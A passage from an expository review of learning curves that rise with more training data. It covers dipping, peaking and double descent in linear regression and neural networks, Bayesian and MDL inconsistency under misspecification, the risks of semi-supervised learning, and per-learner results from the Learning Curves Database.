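*Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves* (Chen, Loog and Krijthe, 2023) studies the same two points with q = 0.001. It splits the expected loss into squared bias, which measures how far the average fitted line is from the data, and variance, which measures how much the line changes from one training set to another. The bias falls as n grows, but the variance rises faster. Nearly all small training sets give a slope of 10, while larger ones more often include a rare example and give a different slope.

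Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in variance to a mismatch between the model and the data. They show that the variance could not rise if y were βx plus noise that averages zero and does not depend on x. The variance of the estimated slope would then be the noise variance times the average of 1/Σx², which falls with each added example.

The condition about independent noise matters even when the line is right. Suppose the rare point at x = 1 has y = 1 half the time and y = 19 the other half. Its average is 10, so the line 10x is now the best possible predictor under squared loss, and the class contains it. The rare example still misses that line by 9, above or below, so the first-order formula and the 24% rise are unchanged. A class can contain the best predictor and still give a rising curve if the noise is much larger at some inputs than at others. If the class assumed equal noise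 everywhere, it would still be misspecified as a model of the whole distribution.

The expected loss can also rise with more training data when the model includes an intercept. Loog and colleagues computed a learning curve that shows this for least squares on a distribution over three points, one of which has 98% of the probability. They have no general proof for models with an intercept.

### Hinge loss and absolute loss

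The error rate can also rise under the hinge loss. In one example, the common point is at x = 0.01 with label −1 and the rare one is at x = 1 with label +1, again with q = 0.00001. A line through the origin gives both points the same label, so at best it gets only the rare one wrong. But a single rare example is a hundred times as far from zero, so it outweighs up to 99 common ones and makes the learner label every common example wrongly.

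The expected hinge loss rises from about 102q at n = 1 to 202q at n = 100. Over the same range, the expected error rate rises from 0.002% to about 0.1%, because a larger training set is more likely to contain a rare example. At n = 102, one rare example can no longer change the sign of the slope, and the error rate drops to about 0.001%.

Loog and colleagues plotted a sawtooth learning curve for absolute loss, using the original points, (1, 1) and (0.1, 1), with q = 0.1. The total absolute loss is piecewise linear in the slope, so its minimum is at a slope of 1 or 10. The expected loss is 0.81 at a slope of 1 and 0.90 at a slope of 10. The learner chooses the better slope, 1, if rare examples make up at least one eleventh of the training set.

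Up to n = 11, one rare example is enough for the learner to choose the better slope, but from n = 12 it needs two. At that point the probability of choosing the worse slope jumps from 31% to 66%, and the expected loss rises from 0.838 to 0.869. The loss falls to 0.841 by n = 22, then rises to 0.863 at n = 23, when the learner starts to need three rare examples.

Chen and colleagues prove that these jumps never stop. Each time n passes a multiple of 11, one more count of rare examples leads to the worse slope, and the probability of that new count always exceeds the drop in probability of the counts that already led there. The jumps become smaller and the curve tends to 0.81. So for this problem, absolute loss violates monotonicity at infinitely many sample sizes under a single distribution, whereas squared loss needs a new distribution for each later peak.

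### A penalty can create or remove the rise

Regularisation adds a penalty on large coefficients to the training loss. Loog and colleagues give a case in which the learning curve for ordinary least squares only falls, but the curve with the penalty rises at some sample sizes. The points are again (1, 1) and (0.1, 1), with q = 0.01 and a penalty weight of 0.01/n.

The expected loss rises with n because the learner happens to start close to the best slope for this distribution, which is 5.48. After one common example, the penalty halves the fitted slope from 10 to 5. As n grows, the penalty has less effect and the slope moves back towards 10. But at n = 1 the penalty lowers the expected loss from 0.81 to 0.41.

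The opposite happens in an experiment by Chen and colleagues with q = 0.001, where the curve rises for unpenalised least squares but falls all the way from 1 to 40 examples with a fixed penalty of 0.1β². Yet at n = 1 the penalised learner's expected loss is 0.83, ten times the unpenalised learner's, because the penalty shrinks the slope from 10 to 0.9. The direction of a curve therefore doesn't show which learner is better at a given sample size.

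### What holds when the model is right

Some learners never get worse with more data. Loog and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is globally monotone when it fits the mean of a normal model with known covariance to bounded data. The excess loss is a constant divided by n, even if the data are not normal. If instead the mean is known and the variance is estimated, then for any chosen n, some non-normal distribution makes the expected loss rise at that n.

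Whether the variance estimate is monotone for data that really are normal remained open until Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that it is. They measure the excess log loss, which is how much worse the fitted distribution predicts new data than the true one. For a single variable with known mean it is

½ [ψ(n/2) − log(n/2) + n/(n − 2) − 1],

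where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The excess is infinite for n up to 2, then 0.82 at n = 3, 0.36 at n = 4 and 0.07 at n = 10. Every extra example helps, though less than the one before. The result extends to several variables with unknown means and covariances, and to the scale of a gamma distribution. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, which Sellke and Yin checked.

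The theorem covers linear regression with normal inputs and noise, but only when there are more examples than variables. Otherwise the expected log loss is infinite, so the theorem does not rule out peaking.

### Peaking in linear regression

Peaking can happen even when the class contains the true model, the noise is the same everywhere and the learner minimises the loss plotted on the learning curve. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces peaking to experiments that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989. Their classifier was the pseudo-Fisher discriminant, a version of the least-squares classifier that works with any number of features. When there are more features than examples, many linear functions fit the training set exactly, and this method chooses the one with the smallest coefficients. Its squared loss and its error rate often both peak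 where the number of examples n is close to the number of features d.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak in a simple case. The d features are independent and standard normal, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise of variance σ². Write ‖β‖² for the sum of the squared true coefficients. For n below d and large d,

squared bias = (1 − n/d)² ‖β‖²,

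variance ≈ (n/d)(1 − n/d) ‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n).

The bias falls with every example, but the last term of the variance grows without limit as n approaches d. When n exceeds d, the bias is zero and the variance is about σ² d/(n − d), which falls as n grows.

That last term comes from how the fit accommodates a new example. When n is just below d, almost all of the new input vector lies in directions that the earlier examples already cover. Only a small part, with a squared length of about d − n out of d, points in a new direction. The learner must match the new label exactly, noise included, without changing its fit to the earlier examples, so it can adjust only along that small part, which takes a large coefficient. When n is far below d, the new part is long and a small coefficient is enough. When n is above d, the learner no longer has to fit every label exactly, and the noise starts to average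 out.

In Nakkiran's main example, d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1. The formulas give an excess squared loss of 0.19 at n = 900 and 1.00 at n = 990. Adding 90 examples therefore makes the model no better than one that always predicts zero.

A curve can also have more than one peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, using a problem with 30 features, 15 of which have ten times the variance of the others. The loss peaks at about 15 examples, when the learner has just enough examples to fit the high-variance features, and again at 30. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes earlier work that found two peaks in neural networks too, due to label noise and the non-linearity of the network's units.

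### A well-chosen penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared loss, equal to λ times the sum of squared coefficients. For the simple case above, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues prove that the best λ is dσ²/‖β‖² at every n, and that with this λ the expected loss never rises as n grows. The expected loss also never rises with any larger fixed λ, though it is higher.

With the best penalty, the excess loss is the expected value of a sum of d terms of the form σ²/(s² + λ). Each s is a singular value of the table of training inputs and measures how far the inputs spread in one direction. When the singular values are listed in order of size, adding an example cannot reduce any of them, so no term can grow. The positive λ keeps each term finite even when s is close to zero, as happens near n = d.

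In the example with 1,000 features, the best λ is 10. The large-d formulas give these values:

| Training examples | Excess loss without penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty makes a tenfold difference close to the peak but almost none far from it. In practice σ and ‖β‖ are unknown, so λ has to be chosen from the training data, and generalised cross-validation is a standard way to do this. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that this method finds the asymptotically best penalty in high-dimensional linear models, even when the model is misspecified, as long as the specification error tends to zero.

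The guarantee does not hold for every distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two features in which the best predictor is linear. With probability 98%, an example involves only feature 1 and its label is exactly 1. Otherwise it involves only feature 2, and its label is +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best λ for each n, the expected loss rises from below 8.157 at n = 1 to above 8.179 at n = 2. Unavoidable noise accounts for 8 of this loss. When the training set contains both kinds of example, a large penalty would be best for the noisy feature and no penalty for the clean one, but λ has to be the same for both. The noise depends on the input, as it does in the example with labels 1 and 19.

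They conjecture that tuned ridge regression is monotone for all normally distributed inputs with constant noise, including correlated inputs. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) studies this question in the limit where n and d grow together. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) reports that in this limit the loss of optimally tuned ridge regression increases with d/n, so more data help. With a fixed penalty, the loss may not be monotone.

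Nakkiran and colleagues also measured classification error on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten categories. They computed 500 random non-linear features of each image and fitted a linear classifier to them. As the training set grew, the error rate rose and then fell when the penalty was too small, but only fell with the best penalty.

Some linear classifiers avoid the peak without a penalty. Loog, Viering and colleagues cite experiments in which the error of a linear support vector machine fell steadily on problems where the pseudo-Fisher discriminant's error peaked. They also describe how Skurichina and Duin improved the discriminant at n = d by adding features of pure noise, which raises d and so moves the classifier away from its peak.

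### Peaking in neural networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained Transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to translate from German to English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 examples. For some network sizes, the test loss was higher with 18,000 examples. With image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they found network sizes for which four times as many examples did not lower the test error.

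They explain both results by effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. Test error tends to peak when n is close to this number. Adding data usually lowers the curve of test error against network size, but it also moves the peak towards larger networks. A network that could easily fit 4,000 examples may only just fit 18,000, and its test error can rise if the shift in the peak outweighs the general improvement.

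The effect was strongest when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the peak was often only a plateau. The translation data had no added noise and still produced a peak, but both training sets were small subsets of a collection of about 160,000 sentences, and the networks trained for a fixed 80,000 steps. When Nakkiran and colleagues instead stopped training when test error was lowest, they found no case in which more data hurt, though they knew of no reason one could not exist.

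Early stopping keeps a network from fitting its training set exactly, which may be why the effect is rare in large systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. Those studies concern the peak in error as network size grows, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of sample size.

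The cause is less certain in deep networks than in linear regression. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to variance, as in Nakkiran's formula. An experiment by Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, supports a similar explanation. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, so the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10, for a log loss of 2.303. Near the peak, ordinary training produced a log loss of 8.659. Averaging the predictions of many networks, sampled to approximate all those plausible given the data, reduced it to 2.303.

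With random labels there is nothing to learn, so the excess loss must arise because a single fitted network is confident when it extends memorised noise to new images. Cheng and Spiegel varied the network's width but kept the number of examples fixed, so they did not directly test whether averaging also removes the rise with sample size.

The table compares the three kinds of rise.

| | Dipping | Rise in the loss being minimised | Peaking |
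|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need misspecification? | Yes: the class lacks the best classifier or the function that minimises the surrogate | No: noise that depends on the input is enough | No |
| Does it need a mismatched objective? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the curve recover? | No | Yes, but under absolute loss ever smaller rises can recur without end | Yes |

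## Do Bayesian methods or unlabelled data avoid the problem?

The learners discussed so far fit one model and predict from it. A Bayesian learner instead weights all the models in its class. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each model is before the learner sees any data. It then multiplies each model's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data, and rescales the products to sum to 1. The rescaled weights form the posterior, and the learner uses them to average the models' predictions.

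### When the prior is right

If learning problems come from the same distribution that the learner uses as its prior, the expected loss averaged over problems never rises with more data. Loog and Viering derive this from the total evidence theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

With n + 1 examples, a learner could always ignore the last one and predict as it would have with n. A Bayesian learner chooses, for every possible training set, the prediction with the lowest expected loss given that set. It therefore does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses the same examples, including the rule that ignores the last one. This guarantee requires the prior and the likelihood to match reality, and the learner to minimise the same loss we judge it by.

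The guarantee covers the average over problems, so a learner can still do worse with more data on a single problem. Loog and Viering give an example by Grünwald and Kotłowski in which the learner estimates a coin's probability of heads, starting from a uniform prior. After k heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the side that came up.

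| Flips seen | Expected log loss, fair coin | Average over all coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.764 | 0.587 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.539 |
| Unlimited | 0.693 | 0.500 |

Before any flips, the learner gives each side a probability of one half, which is correct for a fair coin. The first flip moves that probability to 1/3 or 2/3, so the loss has to rise. This rise is smaller than the drop for a biased coin such as one that lands heads nine times in ten, where the first flip lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.530. The model class contains the true coin in every case, and the error rate for the fair coin stays at 50% whatever the learner predicts. Loog and Viering note that a similar construction works for almost any Bayesian estimation task, since it only needs a problem on which the prior happens to give the right answer.

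If the prior is wrong, even the average error over problems can rise with more data. Loog and Viering describe an analysis of Gaussian process regression, which places a prior directly on functions. The learner assumed the wrong smoothness or noise level, and for inputs at the corners of a hypercube, the average learning curve could have several peaks. A follow-up study tuned the smoothness and noise level during learning, and the curve for the hypercube became monotone.

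### A Bayesian classifier that never recovers

A Bayesian learner with a misspecified model can converge to a bad classifier, much as a learner with a surrogate loss can. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this for a countably infinite class of classifiers.

Bayes' rule requires probabilities, but a classifier outputs only labels. A common way to convert labels to probabilities is to assume that the classifier is wrong with the same probability θ at every input. If it makes k mistakes on n examples, the likelihood is then θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). The learner puts one prior on θ and another on the classifiers.

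In the construction, each classifier reads a single yes-or-no feature of its own and outputs it as the label. One classifier is good and infinitely many are bad. With error rates of 20% and 35%, the data look like this:

- The good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples.
- On 30% of examples, the easy ones, every bad classifier is right.
- On the other 70%, the hard ones, each bad classifier is right or wrong by its own coin toss, which gives it an error rate of 35%.

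The failure is easiest to see with the minimum description length principle (MDL), which is closely related to Bayesian inference. MDL selects the classifier that gives the shortest description of the training labels, counting the bits needed to specify the classifier and to list its mistakes. Specifying a classifier with prior probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits.

A bad classifier gets all 0.7n hard examples right with probability 2^(−0.7n). Among the first 2^(0.7n) bad classifiers, we can therefore expect about one that makes no training mistakes at all. The theorem assumes a prior that falls slowly, giving the kth classifier a probability of roughly 1/k, so naming this one takes about 0.7n bits. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but listing its mistakes takes about nH(0.2) = 0.722n bits, where

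H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ).

At 100,000 examples, the lucky bad classifier needs about 70,000 bits and the good one about 72,200. The gap widens as n grows. MDL keeps switching to a new bad classifier that happens to fit the larger training set, and each gets 35% of new examples wrong. The full Bayesian classifier, which averages over the posterior, does no better. To prove this, Grünwald and Langford make the bad classifiers slightly worse than a coin toss on hard examples, so that a vote among them does not help.

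The theorem still holds if the prior gives the good classifier a probability of 99%. MDL then returns the good classifier after a single example, whatever the label, because describing one label takes no bits under any classifier. MDL's expected error therefore starts at 20% and tends to 35%, which is a dip in the sense defined earlier.

In general, if the best classifier has error rate μ, the construction works for any limiting error below H(μ)/2. Grünwald and Langford also prove that as a Bayesian learner predicts one example after another, the fraction of its predictions that are wrong cannot stay above H(μ).

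| Best error in the class, μ | Limiting error can approach | Upper bound on the running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 72.2% |

The upper bound follows from log loss, measured in bits. Whenever the Bayesian classifier makes a mistake, it gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. Its total log loss is therefore at least its number of mistakes. But the averaged prediction includes the good classifier, so the Bayesian classifier's total log loss exceeds the good classifier's by at most the number of bits needed to identify the good classifier, plus a term of order log n for the unknown θ. The good classifier's total is about nH(μ). For μ = 20% the bound is higher than the error rate of guessing, but when μ is small it does limit the Bayesian classifier's error rate.

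The assumption of a constant error probability θ fails. In a variant of the construction, the good classifier is always right on easy examples and makes all its mistakes on hard ones. It is then the Bayes classifier, so the class contains the best possible classifier and only the noise model is wrong. This variant has the same limiting error.

Other conditions matter too. A class with finite VC dimension would prevent the failure, because it could not contain a perfect fit for every set of labels. A prior that falls faster, such as 1/k^d with d above 1, reduces the highest limiting error to H(μ)/(2d), though some small μ still gives a failure for every d. Changing the criterion also works, even with the same class and prior. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error converges to the best in the class if the learner minimises

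training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln n) / (2n)).

For the lucky bad classifier above, ln(1/P) is about 0.485n, so its score tends to 0.49, while the good classifier's score tends to 0.20.

A Bayesian could object that Bayes' rule was never meant for models that exclude the truth. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it on such models all the time, since they seldom know how the noise in their labels arises. They concede that their proof covers only classifiers that output 0 or 1, whereas Bayesians usually apply this conversion to classifiers with real-valued outputs. For decision trees, people usually give each leaf its own error probability, which avoids the misspecification.

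### Noiseless points in linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in a more ordinary setting. Their learner averages over linear models that use the first p features, with p from 0 to 50, and has standard priors on the coefficients, the noise variance and p. A fair coin decides how each example arises. On tails, the features are independent standard normal variables and

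Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise, with variance 1/20.

When the coin lands heads, all the features and Y are exactly 0. These easy points lie on the true regression line, so the class contains the best possible predictor. The only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

The lowest achievable squared loss is 0.025. Averaged over sample sizes up to 100, the Bayesian learner's loss was about three times that, which is worse than the 0.045 from predicting 0 for every input. The loss curve has a broad hump and recovers slowly. Raising the maximum number of features from 50 to 100 delayed the recovery, which suggests that with infinitely many features the learner might never recover, though Grünwald and van Ommen have no proof. When they replaced the easy points with ordinary ones, the learner did very well. In a version with polynomials, it also did well when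 they trained it without the easy points, so discarding half of the data improved its predictions.

The easy points do harm because they lead the model to underestimate the noise at the ordinary points. With the best-fitting noise variance, the log-likelihood equals −(n/2) log(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. Easy points increase n but add almost nothing to RSS. Suppose there are 50 ordinary points, and an irrelevant feature reduces RSS by 5%. The log-likelihood rises by 1.3, but the Bayesian average over the new coefficient subtracts about ½ log 51, or 2.0, so the posterior favours leaving the feature out. With 50 easy points as well, the gain doubles to 2.6 but the penalty stays at 2.0, so the posterior favours including the feature.

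Grünwald and van Ommen's more general explanation starts from a guarantee for log loss that holds even when the model is wrong. In this experiment, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most about 3 log n, or 14 at n = 100, plus a constant. For any single linear model, a log loss close to the best implies a squared loss close to the best. But the learner predicts with a mixture of models, and this implication doesn't hold for mixtures.

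A single model has to use one noise variance everywhere. The best choice, 1/40, is too large for the easy points and half the true value for the others. Models with different coefficients agree when all features are 0 and disagree elsewhere, so a mixture of them makes precise predictions at the easy points and spread-out predictions at the rest. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model even if its average prediction, which determines the squared loss, is poor. So this failure again combines a misspecified class with a mismatch between the loss that the method handles well, here log loss, and the loss on the learning curve, here squared loss. Grünwald and van Ommen consider standard Bayesian inference "just fine" for someone who cares only about log loss.

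### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their repair is to give the data less weight. A generalised posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η, the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged forever. In the calculation with the irrelevant feature, η = ½ is enough to reverse the decision:

| Data | η | Gain from the feature | Cost of its coefficient | Favoured |
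|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary points | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Leave out |
| 50 ordinary, 50 easy | 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | Include |
| 50 ordinary, 50 easy | ½ | 1.3 | 1.6 | Leave out |

The right η depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner has to choose it from the data. The obvious Bayesian method picks the η whose averaged predictions have the lowest total log loss when each example is predicted from the ones before it. This tends to select an η close to 1, because the mixtures that cause the problem have low log loss under this measure. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, scores each η by the average log loss of the individual models in the posterior, instead of the log loss of their averaged prediction. The two scores are nearly equal when the models' predictions are similar, but the SafeBayes score is much higher when they differ, so the method lowers η until the posterior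 concentrates.

SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 in the polynomial version. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many examples as with a correct model to reach the same loss. That is as good as one could expect, since half of the examples carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Selecting the number of features by cross-validation, or by the standard criteria AIC and BIC, caused severe problems on the same data.

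In another version, the learner always uses all 50 features, and misspecification explains less of the hump. With the number of features fixed, the easy points affect only the intercept, and the average prediction is the same as in ridge regression on the ordinary points with a penalty of 1/η. Standard Bayes has η = 1, so its penalty is 1. By the formula of Nakkiran and colleagues, the best penalty is 50 × 0.05/0.04, or 62.5. The hump is therefore largely ordinary peaking under too small a penalty, and the penalty is too small because typical coefficients under the prior are much larger than the true ones. A correct noise model would not remove the hump, since the best penalty in the correct-model experiment is still about 31. SafeBayes also beat standard Bayes in that experiment, which surprised Grünwald and van Ommen.

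The theory behind SafeBayes is narrower than the experiments. It guarantees convergence to the best model only if the ratios between the models' probabilities are bounded, and only for an average of all the posteriors computed so far. Grünwald and van Ommen call their distribution "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause such failures. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

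### Unlabelled examples

Unlabelled inputs are often much easier to get than labels. A generative classifier can learn from both labelled and unlabelled examples, because it models the joint distribution of inputs and labels. For an unlabelled example, it sums the joint probability over the possible labels to get the probability of the input alone. If the model class contains the true distribution, both kinds of example lead to it, and more of either eventually helps. *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cozman and Cohen, 2006) shows that when the class is misspecified, the two kinds can lead to different classifiers.

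Their invented example predicts a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Boys and girls are equally common. The mother has no craving in 10% of pregnancies with boys and 80% of those with girls. Weight gain depends only on the craving. It is below 15 pounds for 70% of mothers without a craving and 20% of mothers with one. The best rule predicts a girl exactly when there is no craving, whatever the weight gain, and its error rate is 15%.

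The learner uses naive Bayes, which assumes the features are independent within each class. This assumption is false here because craving affects weight gain. For simplicity, the learner is given the true craving rates and estimates only the share of boys and the weight-gain rates.

| | Labelled data | Unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of low weight gain, girls | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Estimated share of low weight gain, boys | 0.25 | 0.07 |
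| Prediction for craving and low weight gain | Boy | Girl |
| Error rate | 15% | 22% |

With labels, the estimates converge to the true rates within each sex, and the resulting classifier makes the same predictions as the best rule, despite the false assumption. Without labels, the data show only how often each combination of craving and weight gain occurs. Low weight gain without a craving occurs in 31.5% of pregnancies, but the labelled estimates imply 25.3%. Naive Bayes can fit the association between craving and weight gain only through the baby's sex, so it exaggerates the link between sex and weight gain. The estimates made without labels reproduce the frequencies of all four combinations exactly, but they change one prediction for the worse.

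For a mixed training set, Cozman and Cohen prove that if a share s of the examples has labels, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the parameters that maximise

s × E log p(X, Y) + (1 − s) × E log p(X),

where p is the model's probability. In the example, the prediction changes when s falls below about 0.22. A large training set thus has an error rate of 15% with three unlabelled examples for every labelled one, and 22% with four. Extra labelled examples would move the estimates back. Cozman and colleagues (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, likewise show that unlabelled data can raise the error where labelled data would lower it, and attribute the rise to bias.

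Whether unlabelled data help depends on how good the classifier already is. On the UCI Adult dataset, Cozman and Cohen found that adding unlabelled data lowered the error of naive Bayes when only 30 examples had labels, but raised it when the labelled set was larger. Estimates from few labels vary so much that even the biased limit the classifier approaches as unlabelled data are added is an improvement, whereas a classifier trained on many labels is already better than that limit.

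A richer model class can help if the learner can find the right size. *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, a chapter in the same book, reports tests on ten categories of Reuters news articles. The model describes the articles outside a category as a mixture of several topics instead of one. With unlabelled data and the best number of topics for each category, it was more accurate in all ten categories than plain naive Bayes trained on the labelled articles alone. But finding the best number required the test labels. When the number was chosen by cross-validation on the training data, accuracy rose in six categories and fell in four.

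## How often does error rise with more data on real datasets?

The problems in the previous sections are mostly artificial, so they show that error can rise with more data but not how often this happens. For a long time, the evidence from real data consisted of isolated cases. Loog and Viering mention a study of the decision-tree program C4.5 in which one learning curve went up and another 34 did not fit the formulas tried. They also mention nearest-neighbour anomaly detectors that can get worse as the sample grows. Estimating how often error rises takes many learners, many datasets and enough repeats to tell a real rise from noise.

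### The Learning Curves Database

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) describes the largest collection of this kind, version 1.1 of the Learning Curves Database. The main analysis uses 72 classification datasets from OpenML-CC18, a benchmark that excludes datasets that were too easy. A fuller version has 265. All the datasets are tables with one row per example. The 32 learners range from naive Bayes to recent neural networks designed for tables, and all run with their default settings.

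The smallest training set has 16 examples, and each later one is about 9% larger than the last: 16, 18, 20, 21, 23 and so on, up to 81% of the dataset. The remaining examples are for validation and testing. Yan and colleagues repeated this on 25 random splits of each dataset and averaged the 25 error rates at each size to estimate the learning curve.

To decide whether a curve rises, they find the two sizes between which the average error increases most. They then apply a paired t-test, which compares the two error rates within each split, so that differences between splits cancel out. Because the largest of many differences can easily be positive by chance, they use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level of 5% by the number of pairs of sizes. A dataset with 1,000 examples leaves 810 for training, which gives 46 sizes and 1,035 pairs. A rise counts only if its p-value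 is below about 0.00005, so the average rise must be at least 4.7 times its standard error.

Two narrower tests detect dipping and peaking. A curve dips if its error at the largest training set is significantly higher than at some smaller one, and it peaks if its error rises significantly and then falls significantly. Yan and colleagues also test whether each curve is convex, meaning that additional examples bring smaller and smaller improvements. They call a curve ill-behaved if it is non-monotone or non-convex.

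### Results by learner

On the 72 datasets without feature scaling, 9.9% of the curves are non-monotone, meaning that error rises at some point as data is added. Dips appear in 6.1% of the curves and peaks in 5.0%. In total, 14.9% are ill-behaved, a category that also includes curves that only fall, but fall abruptly at some point. The neural network TabNet, for example, has ill-behaved curves on 72.2% of the datasets but non-monotone ones on only 11.1%. A preprint by Yan and colleagues gives slightly different figures (11.1%, 7.1%, 4.4% and 14.3%, in the same order) because it did not yet include TabNet and three other recent learners.

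The averages hide very large differences between learners. This table gives the percentage of the 72 datasets on which each learner shows each behaviour.

| Learner | Non-monotone | Dipping | Peaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small trees) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Nearest class average | 4.2 | 5.6 | 0 |
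| Nearest neighbours | 4.2 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Ridge classifier | 18.1 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| Standard neural network | 18.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.1 | 19.4 | 2.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1 | 1.4 | 37.5 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 44.4 | 30.6 | 12.5 |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | 61.1 | 56.9 | 2.8 |

The last three learners account for more than half of all the non-monotone curves. Among the other 24 in the analysis, the share is 4.9%. (Yan and colleagues write that they left out quadratic discriminant analysis because its results were not reproducible, but their averages match the figures for individual learners only if it is included. Without it, 8.6% of the curves are non-monotone and 5.2% dip.)

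A few learners in the table have more dipping curves than non-monotone ones, even though every dipping curve is also non-monotone. This is because the test for dipping compares earlier sizes only with the last one, so it involves far fewer pairs and a milder correction for multiple comparisons.

The learners that dip on Loog and Duin's artificial problem rarely dip on the 72 real datasets. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine, linear discriminant analysis, the ridge classifier (least squares with a penalty) and the nearest-average rule from the motor example have 360 curves in total, and 10 of them dip. Distributions that make these methods permanently worse with more data therefore appear to be uncommon among these datasets. The sigmoid support vector machine, which compares inputs through an S-shaped function, dips on 41 of the 72.

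Even the most reliable learners can make more errors with more data. Yan and colleagues report severe dipping by ensemble methods on a dataset of endgames from the Chinese board game Dou Shou Qi.

### Which rises have a known cause?

The peaks of linear discriminant analysis are the best understood. They occur where the number of training examples is close to the number of features, as the theory of peaking predicts. The 37.5% figure is probably an underestimate, because about 15% of the datasets have fewer than 16 features, and a peak on those datasets would come before the first measurement.

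Many peaks in the standard neural network's error come from training on small batches of examples. If the size of the training set is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch can be tiny. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 leaves a last batch of one example. Such a batch can disrupt training, so the error jumps at particular training set sizes, whatever the dataset. These peaks disappear when the features are standardised (shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1).

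Scaling helps only some of the learners. For those that appear in all three versions of the database, the share of ill-behaved curves is 14.3% without scaling, 13.5% when every feature runs from 0 to 1, and 11.2% with standardisation. The share of dips is 7.1%, 8.5% and 6.3%. (Two naive Bayes learners can't handle negative values and so have no standardised curves.) Three learners change a great deal:

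| Non-monotone curves | No scaling | Range 0 to 1 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge classifier | 18.1% | 1.4% | 16.7% |
| Standard neural network | 18.1% | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Nearest class average | 4.2% | 18.1% | 6.9% |

The ridge classifier's result fits the earlier finding that a large enough penalty removes the peak. The classifier's default penalty is fixed, so it has more effect on features scaled to between 0 and 1 than on standardised features, which vary more. Yan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

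The causes of the dips are an open problem, according to Yan and colleagues. Misspecification is a plausible cause, because most of these learners minimise something other than the error rate and simple models rarely describe real tables exactly, but the database does not measure it.

One comparison in the database bears on misspecification. The usual encoding of a categorical feature breaks the independence assumption of naive Bayes, because it replaces the feature with several yes-or-no columns of which exactly one is "yes". Yan and colleagues therefore added versions of naive Bayes that model categorical features properly. On the 265 datasets, this lowered the share of ill-behaved curves from 24.9% to 21.5% for the Gaussian version, but raised it from 7.9% to 10.6% for the multinomial version and left it almost unchanged for the Bernoulli version, at 28.3% and 28.7%. Removing this modeling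 error did not reliably improve the curves, but other errors remain and many of the datasets have no categorical features, so the comparison can't rule out misspecification in general as a cause.

### Why the first version reached a milder conclusion

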